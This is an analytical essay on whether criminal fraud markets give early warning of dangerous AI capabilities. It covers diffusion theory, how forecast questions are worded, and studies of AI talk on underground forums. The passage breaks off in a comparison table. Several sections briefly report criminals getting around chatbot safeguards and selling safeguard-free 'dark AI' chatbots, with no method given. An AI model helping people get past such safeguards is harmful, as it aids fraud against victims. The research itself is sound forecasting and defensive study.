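# Criminal fraud markets as leading indicators of how AI capabilities spread

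## How criminal markets take up new technology

A criminal fraud market is a place where people trade what they need to commit fraud. It may be an online forum, a chat channel or a web shop. Sellers offer goods and services such as stolen card numbers, imitation bank websites, rented servers and help laundering money. Outsiders can watch much of this trade because sellers have to advertise. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, traders have also discussed, sold and used artificial intelligence (AI), including deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio imitating a real or invented person) and chatbots that draft scam messages.

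This visibility could make the markets useful beyond police work. Governments and AI developers worry about dangerous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. They would like some notice before such a capability spreads from its first users to a wider population. Fraudsters have money to gain and few scruples, so one might expect them to be among the first users. Watching them could then give early warning, but if they usually adopt technology late, it would mostly show what has already happened.

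In economics, a leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing being predicted. In many places, for example, builders need a permit before starting work, so a jump in permits in spring usually means more construction in summer. Cement deliveries rise and fall with construction, so they are a coincident indicator. The number of finished houses changes last, so it is a lagging indicator. These labels depend on what the measure is compared with, and the number of finished houses is also a leading indicator of curtain sales.

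Building permits are a good leading indicator of construction because the law requires them before building starts. No law requires criminals to use a technology for fraud before anyone uses it for something worse, so any argument that fraud comes first has to be based on how criminals adopt technology in practice.

### Crime as a service

In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) traces hacking back to students experimenting on university mainframes in the late 1950s. Early hackers were not motivated by money, and he dates the real growth of profit-driven cybercrime to the turn of the millennium, when online marketplaces for stolen data began to attract hundreds and sometimes thousands of members. His account draws on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries.

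*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how ordinary economics changed the trade in criminal tools. The people who wrote the tools sold them at first, but the tools were hard to use, and a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Eventually the writers found it more profitable to keep the tools, run them themselves and sell access with support included, a model known as crime as a service. A customer who wants to knock a website offline now pays a few pounds to a "booter", a service that floods the site with traffic, instead of buying attack software.

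The same thing happened to most other parts of the business. Different people specialise in each of the activities that Lusthaus lists as things cybercriminals do for profit. These include malware, rented botnets (networks of hijacked computers), "bulletproof" hosting (whose owners ignore complaints), stolen data, scams and turning the takings into cash.

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) traces one scheme from end to end. A spammer wants to sell fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys fake accounts in bulk from a specialist, who has paid other people to disguise where the sign-ups come from, solve CAPTCHAs and receive the confirmation codes by text message. Other suppliers provide the web address and hosting. When a victim clicks, a separate organisation takes the order, charges the card, has a factory send the bag and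 pays the spammer a commission. The spammer only needs to know how to attract buyers.

Present-day scams have the same structure on a far larger scale. Tom Robinson of the blockchain-tracing firm Elliptic writes in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026) that a scam operator needs people to target, the means to reach and deceive them, and a way to move the money. "Guarantee" marketplaces on the messaging app Telegram sell all of these. The largest, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion in transactions, against $216 million for Silk Road, the best-known of the early dark-web markets. Much of the $31 billion was presumably money being laundered rather than payment for tools, so it is a poor measure of the trade in technology. The US Justice Department alleges that Huione's channels carried stolen card and identity data alongside offers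 to launder the proceeds of romance and investment scams.

Some suppliers operate on an industrial scale. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) describes seven Latvians who ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the phone numbers. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts by the time police arrested the group in October 2025.

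Lusthaus finds this trade puzzling because the parties are anonymous, make their living dishonestly and cannot sue each other. The markets rely on reputations, escrow (a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive) and deposits used to compensate cheated customers. These safeguards only partly work, and Europol still finds "exit scams", in which administrators shut a market and take the users' funds, to be endemic. Buyers who hear of an impressive new tool therefore have good reason to suspect that it does not exist.

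Criminals who buy attack tools do not need much technical skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, rank people in cybercrime by technical understanding. Very few can discover a new kind of attack, and most of those work for governments, universities or security companies. Below them are people who can break into a system with known methods, then those who package the methods into tools. The people who do most of the direct harm, whom Collier and Clayton call entrepreneurs, buy these tools and are good at marketing and organisation. One example is a 17-year-old English schoolboy who set up an imitation gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts to bring in victims. Police found 197 PayPal accounts in his possession that had received £323,000. Collier and Clayton consider the fraud run-of-the-mill, though the judge called it sophisticated.

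A new technology can spread through the service trade only where suppliers sell a service that can use it, and the range of those services is less certain than these cases suggest. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of sales on anonymous online markets, starts by noting that outsourcing lowers the barriers for newcomers, but that nobody had established which parts of a criminal operation suppliers successfully sell as commodities.

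### Rogers's theory of diffusion

In the early 1960s, the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed the standard account of how innovations spread. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is one of the few studies to apply it to crime. Rogers describes diffusion as a kind of communication in which news of an innovation passes over time through certain channels among the members of a social system. Each person first learns of the innovation, then forms an opinion of it, decides for or against it (often after a trial), puts it to use, and finally confirms or reverses the decision. Someone who has heard of a tool, or even tried it, may therefore be far from relying on it.

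People go through this at different times, and Rogers divided them into five groups.

| Group | Share of eventual users | Running total | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Enjoy novelty and tolerate uncertainty |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Choose selectively; others follow their opinion |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Follow the early adopters' lead |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Want more evidence, or feel social pressure |
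| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Distrust disruption of their routines |

The percentages are a convention, not measurements. Rogers assumed that adoption times follow a bell curve and divided the curve at the average and at whole standard deviations from it. Real innovations spread faster or slower than the scheme suggests, and many are never adopted beyond the first group.

Cumulative adoption follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. In the simplest mathematical model, the rate of new adoption is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who have already adopted, because growth needs both users to spread the word and non-users to hear it. When *p* is 2.5%, at the end of the innovator phase, the product is about 0.024. When *p* is 50%, it is 0.25, so adoption is about ten times faster. This makes early warning difficult, because adoption is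 slowest when a warning would be most useful.

Dupont and colleagues list five perceived attributes of a technology that affect how steep its adoption curve gets: relative advantage over what the adopter uses now, compatibility with the adopter's needs and values, complexity, trialability (whether the adopter can experiment with it first) and observability (whether the adopter can see it working for others). A criminal service with a cheap trial and a help desk is easier to test and use. Observability is harder to judge, because sellers want their successes known but fraudsters have good reason to keep a profitable new trick quiet.

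The claim that criminals as a group adopt technology early compared with the rest of society is easily confused with the claim that some criminals adopt it before others. Surveys of underground forums mostly cover adoption among criminals, but an early-warning system depends on criminals adopting a technology before the next group does.

### Six stages of a criminal innovation

Rogers's theory describes who adopts an existing innovation. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) instead examine what a criminal business needs to grow, treating the criminal as the founder of a start-up. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, illustrates all six stages of their account reasonably well.

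1. Preconditions make the crime possible at all. Large-scale ransomware needed a way for strangers to pay across borders without a bank stopping the transfer, and cryptocurrency provided one.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep most people out. Ransomware sellers lowered them by renting out the malware together with a control panel and storage for stolen files. The customer still has to get it onto the victim's machines, name a price and launder the money.
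3. Paths to scale are the routes beyond small experiments, which criminals compete to find. Ransomware gangs moved from private individuals to companies, and began copying data before locking it, so that a victim with good backups still had a reason to pay.
4. Bottlenecks hold growth back. Many victims could not work out how to buy Bitcoin, so gangs set up customer service to talk them through it.
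5. Weak defence lets the business continue. Some gangs attack only foreign targets while their own government looks away, and police requests for evidence move slowly across borders.
6. Saturation finally limits growth, as criminals compete for the same victims and resources. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 while attacks were still rising, so ransomware had apparently not got this far.

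Anderson and colleagues say that the framework may help to predict which new crimes will succeed. I would take the "may" seriously, because the stages put the obstacles in order but don't show when they will be overcome. One bottleneck can hold a technology back for years, and the technology can then spread quickly once somebody removes it. Until then, its user count would look much the same as that of a technology that will never spread.

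### Why criminals might be early, and why they might be late

Criminals may adopt new technology early because they face fewer constraints than legitimate businesses. A bank adopting new technology has to satisfy regulators, lawyers and customers. Thomas and colleagues describe an underground with labour on demand, few sunk costs and no regulation, where people constantly try new business ideas. Most of these fail, and the profitable ones soon attract imitators. Criminals also lose little when an attempt fails, and can take their profit the same day when one succeeds. An organisation that pays its spammers only by commission loses no money on those who make no sales, and an attacker who tries a known flaw on thousands of systems needs only a small percentage of them to be vulnerable. A tool that makes mistakes nine times out of ten could therefore be good enough for a fraudster, even if it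 would be useless to a hospital.

Criminal markets have sometimes taken up new technology before lawful businesses did. When Silk Road opened in 2011, it took payment in Bitcoin, which was two years old and accepted by hardly any lawful shops. Criminals can move even faster when a new method is easy. Collier and Clayton cite Heartbleed (2014) and the Log4j flaw (2021), two simple weaknesses in very widely used software, as cases where attackers compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

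The opposing argument is that criminals are poor, busy and satisfied with what they have. They cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so they must pay for any development out of their takings. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's computer security researchers, compares them to a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They also have almost no research capacity. Hughes and colleagues add that news of new methods spreads poorly, that rivals and police shut down many ventures early, and that the legal technology industry hires away skilled people. The distrust that Lusthaus describes makes all of these problems worse.

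Criminals are slow to take up new technology mainly because their old tools still work. Collier and Clayton wrote in 2022 that phishing kits, ready-made fake login pages for stealing passwords, had barely changed in 15 years. The teenagers who broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015 used a method that existed before they were born. Rowhammer, an ingenious attack on computer memory published by academics, has never been used at any scale outside the laboratory. Encrypted phones are a milder example. EncroChat sold secure handsets to organised criminals and changed how they worked, but Hughes and colleagues class it with services that repurposed existing technology. Specialist suppliers built the phones, not the established gangs.

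More evidence supports the view that criminals adopt new technology late, but that evidence is less independent than it looks. Clayton and Collier wrote the 2022 paper together, both worked on *Silicon den*, and Collier is also an author of the 2026 study. Thomas and colleagues left open whether the service trade they described had yet spread widely among criminals.

The cases conflict less than the arguments do. Bitcoin was free to download, and the Log4j flaw took almost no skill to exploit, but Rowhammer needed expert work before thieves could use it. Criminals seem to adopt technology quickly when it is ready to use and slowly when they would have to develop it themselves, which is roughly what one would expect from Rogers's attribute of complexity. If so, the date of an invention matters less than the date when somebody, often a lawful company, turns it into a product that an unskilled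 person can use.

Criminal fraud could be a leading indicator even if criminals adopt technology late. Fraudsters might start using a technology years after the laboratory that invented it, but still before the people who would do the most damage with it.

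## Stating the forecast: what is predicted, from which signal, and how far ahead

"Fraud predicts AI danger" is too vague for anyone to say afterwards whether it came true. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to imagine handing their question to a clairvoyant, who should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. To answer a question about fraud and AI danger, the clairvoyant would need to know which measure of fraud, which danger, among which people and by what date.

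Two announcements by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) show how a vague forecast can be judged either right or wrong. On 3 November 2026, the agency warned that incidents could soon surge, though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the flood of newly discovered software flaws (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, it described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since they concern different quantities and neither includes a number. Anyone who had predicted that AI hacking would take off by the autumn could have cited the second announcement as evidence of success, while a critic could have cited the first as evidence of failure.

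### Three outcomes that fraud might predict

Observers who see criminals selling AI software that breaks into computer networks with little human help might predict that the same capability will reach more criminals, including beginners. The NCSC expected this in May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* describes skilled criminals getting around the safeguards on available models and selling the result as a service, which helps novices "from a low base". This kind of spread should be visible in fraud markets because much of it happens through them. But the forecast can easily become trivial. If the signal is an advert and the outcome is a sale, it amounts to saying that goods on offer find buyers.

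A bolder prediction is that the same capability will soon reach ordinary users and firms. That requires criminals to have it before everyone else, but in this example lawful security testers had the tools first. The NCSC says that the attack software in use in autumn 2026 came from "red teaming", in which professionals attack a client's systems to find the weak points.

Governments would probably most like to predict a third outcome, the spread of a different dangerous capability. AI-written scam messages might be an early sign of AI-run computer break-ins or of AI help with biological weapons. This warning would be more useful because it would come before the worse harm. But the forecast also assumes that whatever lets fraudsters adopt AI lets other people adopt the more dangerous capability, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

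The population also matters. The FBI's fraud figures come from people who complain to an American agency, while the NCSC deals with incidents affecting the UK. A signal from an English-language forum might predict one of these but have little to do with the other.

### The stages of adoption that outsiders can see

"Adoption" is as vague as "danger". FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, gives the example of asking whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. Expanding could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which may come months apart. Criminal adoption likewise has at least five observable stages.

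Talk is usually the earliest signal, and an observer can see it within hours. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, for words related to AI. Monthly matches rose from an average of 1.4 before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 afterwards. Talk shows that people have heard of a technology, but not that anyone has used it. Silence is hard to interpret too. AI was first mentioned in the bank fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the money-laundering community after 27 months. The two communities produced only eight mentions in total. Launderers may have had no use for AI, or those who did may have kept quiet.

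Sellers can advertise a product before it works, so an offer for sale shows only that the seller expects demand. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont, the criminologist whose forum study applied Rogers's theory, proposes measuring the share of criminal products on sale that claim to use AI. Sellers are unlikely to hide the use of AI if it attracts buyers. Dupont adds that "advertising does not mean adoption", and his own material supports this, since many of the products were mainstream chatbots resold through a new interface and some services soon disappeared.

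Repeat sales at a stable price are better evidence. A customer who comes back has already tried the product, which matters in a market full of swindlers. Repeat sales still don't show what customers do with the tool, or whether it earns them more than their old method did. An observer needs months of records to establish the pattern, and some of the trade is hidden. Sundriyal and colleagues presume that deals which start on Dread continue in private messages or through escrow.

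Confirmed incidents come next. In October 2026, for example, attackers reportedly used an AI framework to compromise the European Commission. Such a case shows that the capability works outside a laboratory, but not that it is common. Hughes and colleagues note that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major phenomenon, and that an eye-catching case may never lead to widespread harm. The public learns of these cases only after a victim notices the attack, investigators identify the tool and somebody publishes the finding.

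Measurable loss comes last. The FBI first counted AI separately in its figures for 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. In a comment quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the FBI said it finds these complaints through victims' own statements and keywords. The figures therefore show that many people lost money in schemes they connect with AI, but not that AI caused the losses. The annual report normally appears the following spring, so a loss in January takes more than a year to appear in it.

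A forecaster has to date a signal from the day it became available. Sundriyal and colleagues collected posts until January 2026 and published their paper in November. If forum talk in January had run three months ahead of some outcome, a reader of the paper would have learned of the signal seven months after the outcome. Someone collecting the same posts live could have had the full three months' warning.

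### A question that can be scored

Forecasters have already turned fraud figures into questions with definite answers. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked whether losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2022 would reach $9.0 billion, up from $6.9 billion the year before. It specified which document would resolve the question and when it was expected. The crowd put the chance at 81%, and the total came to $10.3 billion.

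AI-assisted intrusion is harder because the counts barely exist. Computer Weekly reports one possible starting point: between January and May 2026 the NCSC managed 200 incidents, of all kinds, affecting the UK's critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it. A model question could then read:

> Will the NCSC state, in a document published by 31 December 2027, that between 1 January and 31 May 2027 it managed at least 100 incidents affecting UK critical national infrastructure in which the attacker used AI to find or exploit a weakness?

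The threshold of 100 is half the total for the same months of 2026. A threshold of two would make "yes" nearly certain and one of 2,000 would make it nearly impossible, so we would learn very little from either. The wording excludes attacks in which AI only drafted an email. The NCSC decides which incidents count, so the total could reach 100 just because the agency counted more generously. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail.

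The question also needs a rule in case the NCSC publishes no count, which is quite possible because it put no figure on the rise it announced in November. Scoring a missing count as "no" would make this partly a forecast of the agency's publishing habits. Voiding the question is fairer but may leave nothing to score. The FBI publishes a number every year, so a question about AI-related complaints would almost certainly get an answer. However, that number would measure how often victims mention AI, which could rise because of news coverage alone. I would ask both questions and treat the FBI one as a weak substitute.

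So far this is only a forecast about intrusion. To test fraud markets as a signal, researchers have to decide in advance how the signal changes the probability. Suppose they record the share of new fraud listings that claim to use AI on five named forums in each half of 2026. They might forecast 60% if the share doubles from the first half to the second, and 20% if it doesn't. The signal period ends on 31 December and the outcome period starts the next day, so the signal can't include the events it is meant to predict. Using listings for AI scam tools would test whether one capability predicts another, while using listings for AI break-in tools would test spread among criminals.

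### How the wording changes the answer

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) shows how much a forecast's meaning depends on its resolution criteria. The question covered disruption to critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved no. AI use was defined loosely enough that an AI-written phishing email could qualify, and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted" was sufficient evidence. But attacks by criminals did not count, however much AI they used, and neither did pure espionage. The European Commission incident would not have counted even with a later deadline, because neither the EU nor Belgium was on the list of countries. We can therefore infer almost nothing about criminal use of AI from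 the low probability on this question.

Other wordings have produced very different forecasts. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users about a disaster "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Users gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role* (2025) was 19%. Only three people contributed to that forecast, and the two questions cover different years, so the gap cannot be attributed to wording alone.

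A single word can determine whether a forecast holds. In May 2025 the NCSC judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely before 2027. Six months later, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out roughly 80–90% of an espionage campaign. The NCSC's forecast still holds because it was limited to "fully" automated attacks, but the same forecast about "largely automated" attacks would have been much harder to defend.

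Press coverage of the NCSC's annual review in November 2026 contains several forecasts that are easily confused. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in the headline but "likely" in the summary, and gives 2028 as the date. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, refers to AI malware, while Computer Weekly refers to attackers using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". A single AI-planned break-in at a water company would fulfil ABC's forecast but would be far too small to fulfil Computer Weekly's.

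### What would count against the claim

Criminal use of AI may be only a coincident indicator of general use. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expects criminal use to increase "as AI becomes more widely adopted in society", which suggests that the two rise together. If so, a survey of office workers would give the same information much more easily. Criminal use may even lag general use. The Dread data offer some evidence of this, since the surge in talk followed a mainstream release, and Hughes and colleagues find that most of the AI that criminals adopt consists of mainstream, legitimate products.

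Both findings weaken most strongly the idea that fraud shows what ordinary users will have next. They are less of a problem for forecasts about other dangers or other criminals, because beginners may still be months behind the people who post about new tools.

False alarms also have to count against the forecast. If the share of AI listings doubles and intrusion doesn't rise by the deadline, the forecast has failed. Without a deadline, a believer could always say the rise was still coming. The length of the lead also has to be fixed beforehand, because someone who sees the data first and can then pick any lag from three months to three years will usually find one that fits.

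### Why the comparison must be with simpler predictors

A signal can consistently come before an event and still add nothing to a forecast of it. Sales of school uniforms rise in August, before classrooms fill in September, but a calendar is enough to predict full classrooms. Similarly, the release dates of new AI models may be enough to predict how capabilities spread, without looking at fraud. If a capable open-weight model (one that people can download and run without the developer's supervision) comes out in March, fraudsters might use it by May and network intruders by September. Fraud would lead intrusion by four months, but the release date would have given six months' notice.

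The NCSC's explanation of the attacks in autumn 2026 makes model releases a serious rival to fraud markets as a leading indicator. It attributes the attacks' low cost largely to ready-made attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. Release dates and many benchmark scores (results of standard tests of what a model can do) are public on the day of release, and collecting them doesn't require infiltrating a forum or guessing whether an advert is honest.

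Forecasters often neglect such simple information. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast of AI progress in 2025 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch guessed from the reasons a few dozen participants gave that one cause was that forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

Extending the past trend also compares well with expert forecasts of fraud losses. In a May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts what losses the FBI would report under slow and under rapid AI progress to 2030. Reported losses grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. The last column continues that rate from the 2025 total of $20.9 billion.

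| Year of losses | Experts' median, slow AI progress | Experts' median, rapid AI progress | 26% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

The simple calculation falls between the two expert forecasts for 2026 and 2028 but is higher than both for 2031, so the experts evidently expect growth to slow. Anyone who claims that forum data predicted the 2026 total will need a forecast closer to it than the simple calculation's $26 billion.

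Fraud markets might still provide information that benchmarks miss. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of self-spreading malicious software, divides the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. A benchmark score is mainly evidence of ability. Sales in fraud markets could show that criminals are willing to use a model, or that a model with excellent scores is too awkward or expensive for them to use.

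The test should therefore compare a forecast made from benchmark scores and release dates alone with one that also uses the fraud signal. Suppose the simple forecast for the NCSC question is 70%, adding the forum listings lowers it to 60%, and the agency then reports 120 incidents. The forecast with the listings still favored the right answer, but it was less accurate than the one without them. A single result like this could easily be luck, so the comparison needs a series of questions.

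## Measuring adoption from underground forums

An underground forum is an online discussion board, on the open or dark web, devoted partly or wholly to cybercrime. Old posts often stay up for years, so researchers can see what members said about AI in any month since ChatGPT's release. But members rarely state plainly that somebody used a tool and made money with it. Most of the work is finding the relevant conversations among millions of others and judging what they show about adoption.

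### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

Researchers first need a collection of posts. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre builds by automatically copying forum pages. The posts cover subjects from hacking and stolen accounts to romance scams and cheating at video games. Other academics can get access under licence and check the results. Dupont and colleagues instead worked with Flare Systems, a company that in November 2025 was gathering about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums, some of which vet people before admitting them.

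To find threads (a first post and its replies) that might concern AI, Hughes and colleagues next searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If one post matched, they kept the whole thread, because a reply such as "it didn't work for me" is unclear without the question. This produced 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began in or after November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

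That figure can include threads that aren't about AI, because "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words. A thread about a phone model would match, for example. A broad list of search terms catches more of the relevant threads, but also many irrelevant ones that researchers then have to remove. Sundriyal and colleagues used 32 narrower expressions in their study of Dread. They required "GitHub Copilot" or "Microsoft Copilot", for instance, because "copilot" alone was ambiguous. They found 1,102 matching posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total. A narrow list misses posts that refer to an AI tool only as "the bot".

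Hughes and colleagues had 97,895 threads, too many to read carefully, so they used a topic model to group them by subject. The model represents each thread's meaning as a list of numbers and groups threads whose numbers are similar. With a minimum of ten threads per group, it produced 122 groups, 11 of which the researchers identified as being about AI. They could then count the threads in each group by month, but the counts are too low because the model left many AI threads ungrouped.

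They also had an AI model label every thread by whether it was about "vibe coding", which means asking an AI system for code in ordinary language and paying little attention to how the code works. Four labels covered kinds of discussion about vibe coding, such as personal use or help in overcoming a barrier, and the fifth was "other". The model labeled 97.3% of the threads "other". It was poor at telling the four vibe-coding labels apart, so the researchers pooled the 2,603 threads with those labels for reading.

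Finally, two people closely read 3,203 threads: the 2,603 that the model had picked, 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, and 300 drawn at random across topics. One of them also went through more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours on the forum pages themselves.

The threads the model selected were longer, more detailed and overwhelmingly about programming, because the researchers had asked it to find programming. The 600 randomly drawn threads contained other uses of AI that were far more common and did not appear in the model's selection at all. Without the random threads, the researchers would have concluded that criminals mainly use AI to write code.

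### What forum members did with AI up to the end of 2025

AI remained a minor subject. Within the 11 AI topics, Hughes and colleagues never counted more than 100 threads in a month.

Forum members took up AI most readily in businesses that already depended on volume. In search manipulation, for example, people build large numbers of web pages, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. From 2024 they complained of falling income, because many web users now asked a chatbot or read Google's AI summary instead of clicking through. They responded by using AI to write more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books, though small schemes of this kind often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Operators of social media bots used AI to vary their posts, which makes it harder for platforms to recognise the accounts as automated.

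Some romance fraudsters used generated pictures and cloned voices to try to handle more victims at once, and others used them to try to be more convincing to a few. Both approaches still needed a lot of human work. Some fraudsters also complained that lonely people who might once have fallen for a fake girlfriend were now talking to chatbots instead.

In hacking, AI mostly helped people who could already program. They saved time on routine code, often for their lawful day jobs. Beginners got little out of the tools because they couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next. They also had less need for AI because forums are full of ready-made attack scripts that others have already tested. The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw. They also found nobody selling AI automation for the chores of running a criminal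 service, such as setting up servers or managing hijacked computers.

Forum members also had trouble getting around the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards slow criminals down, even though determined people still defeat them.

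Several of these findings rely on what is missing from the forums. The researchers argue that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. This is a fair argument about small-time sellers, who need customers and would advertise an AI product that worked. It is weaker for gangs that make their money directly from victims and gain nothing by explaining their methods. Defenders report deepfake fraud against companies, for example, but forum members mostly shared news stories about it, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups carry it out elsewhere.

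### The spread of Claude in 2026

The University of Edinburgh announced these results in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, with the message "don't panic yet". Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and found one considerable change: from January 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's model Claude en masse for coding.

Forum members used AI mostly to write the ordinary software that any business needs, legal or illegal. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. More members now complained about "technical debt", the problems that build up in code that was written quickly and that nobody fully understands. Members typically announced a finished AI-assisted project and then found that nobody would pay for it. Prices for programming work fell, and Hughes and colleagues describe the help from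 AI as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush".

Lawful software companies adopted the same tools at about the same time, so forum use looks like a coincident indicator of general use. It would be a leading indicator only if forum members had adopted the tools some months before everyone else. The timing probably matched because Anthropic released better models to everybody, and programmers on both sides of the law noticed that they worked. An analyst who saw the forums fill up with talk of Claude in January could have learned as much about where coding was heading by asking at any software firm.

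The dating is only approximate. Hughes and colleagues compare the forums with a general picture of the industry, not with a monthly series of company adoption, so they could miss a lead or lag of a month or two. Their first sample also ended and their second began around January, which could make a change look more sudden than it was.

The close reading for 2026 is also weaker. The labelling model picked 548 of the 575 threads, a method that had exaggerated the importance of coding in the earlier sample. The rise itself is probably real, because a simple count of threads that mention Claude also climbed rapidly in early 2026. *The release of Claude Opus 4.6 correlates with a record rise*, an analysis by the security vendor NordLayer, reports a 44% jump in dark-web discussion of AI after that model came out in February. Neither count separates people who used Claude from people who only talked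 about it, and some forum sellers were swindlers offering access to Claude that they didn't have.

The extended sample covers seven more months than the original and contains about 77,000 more threads. The previous 37 months produced about 98,000, so the extension added roughly four times as many matching threads per month. Talk about AI may have grown that much, but the archive may also have added forums or caught up on old pages, and Hughes and colleagues draw no conclusion from the increase. The data stop about two months before September 2026, when the NCSC says the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began, so they cannot show whether the forums changed before that rise.

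### "Experimental curiosity" on the more selective forums

Dupont and colleagues studied a shorter period, January to July 2025, and more skilled users. They asked Flare's AI search tool how people discuss AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads. After reviewing machine-written summaries of these, they kept 163 threads, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. XSS and Exploit, two forums that restrict membership, supplied 73 of the 163.

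Three exclusion rules account for much of the reduction. The researchers dropped threads about AI-generated pornography, which came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. They also dropped schemes for automated cryptocurrency investing, which looked like attempts by scammers to cheat other criminals, and long lists of free AI tools, some with up to 500 entries, that contained nothing about using them for crime. They then read and coded the remaining threads by hand.

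Lawful products came up in 61 threads. Members named ChatGPT in 32 of these, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Llama and Gemini in six each. The ranking partly reflects a trade-off between freedom from controls and capability. Members liked open-weight models such as DeepSeek's because they found them less restricted and because nobody can monitor a model that runs on the user's own computer. But several thought any model they could run at home was far worse than the best commercial systems. Claude had a reputation for being hard to misuse. Dark AI products, chatbots advertised to criminals as free of safeguards, came up in 50 threads, and most of the 27 products appeared only once or twice.

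Many members doubted that AI was much use. Concerns made up 17.6% of everything the researchers coded, and half of these were doubts about AI's value. Members complained that AI-written code was full of mistakes and that chatbots lost track of complex tasks. Experienced members warned that AI companies monitor conversations and cooperate with the police, and that a criminal chatbot might steal its customers' stolen data. A few refused to use AI at all. One programmer who had dismissed AI-written malware wondered whether he was only trying to protect his job. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* that the security company Sophos found the same worry on underground forums a year later.

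Other members proposed new uses for AI, including chatbots that would let a fraudster rehearse a conversation with a victim, and assistants for scam call centres that would suggest arguments to human staff or speak to victims themselves. AI seemed more promising for fraud than for malware, which members thought still required expertise. In March 2025, Exploit's administrators created a forum section for AI at users' request.

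Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. They place it at the beginning of Rogers's adoption curve, when only a small core of innovators uses a technology.

The small number of threads, 163 from a starting pool of 692,333 posts, is not a very convincing part of their argument, because it depends on their search question and exclusion rules as well as on what criminals were doing. Rogers's percentages are also shares of all eventual users, and nobody knows how many criminals will eventually use AI. The content of the threads is better evidence, because people who were still arguing about which model to use, where to run it and what to use it for had probably not built a business around it.

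### How far the forum studies agree

The three academic studies examined quite different material. They appear in the table as CrimeBB (Hughes and colleagues), Flare (Dupont and colleagues) and Dread (Sundriyal and colleagues).

| | CrimeBB | Flare | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | January to July 2025 | February 2018 to January 2026 |
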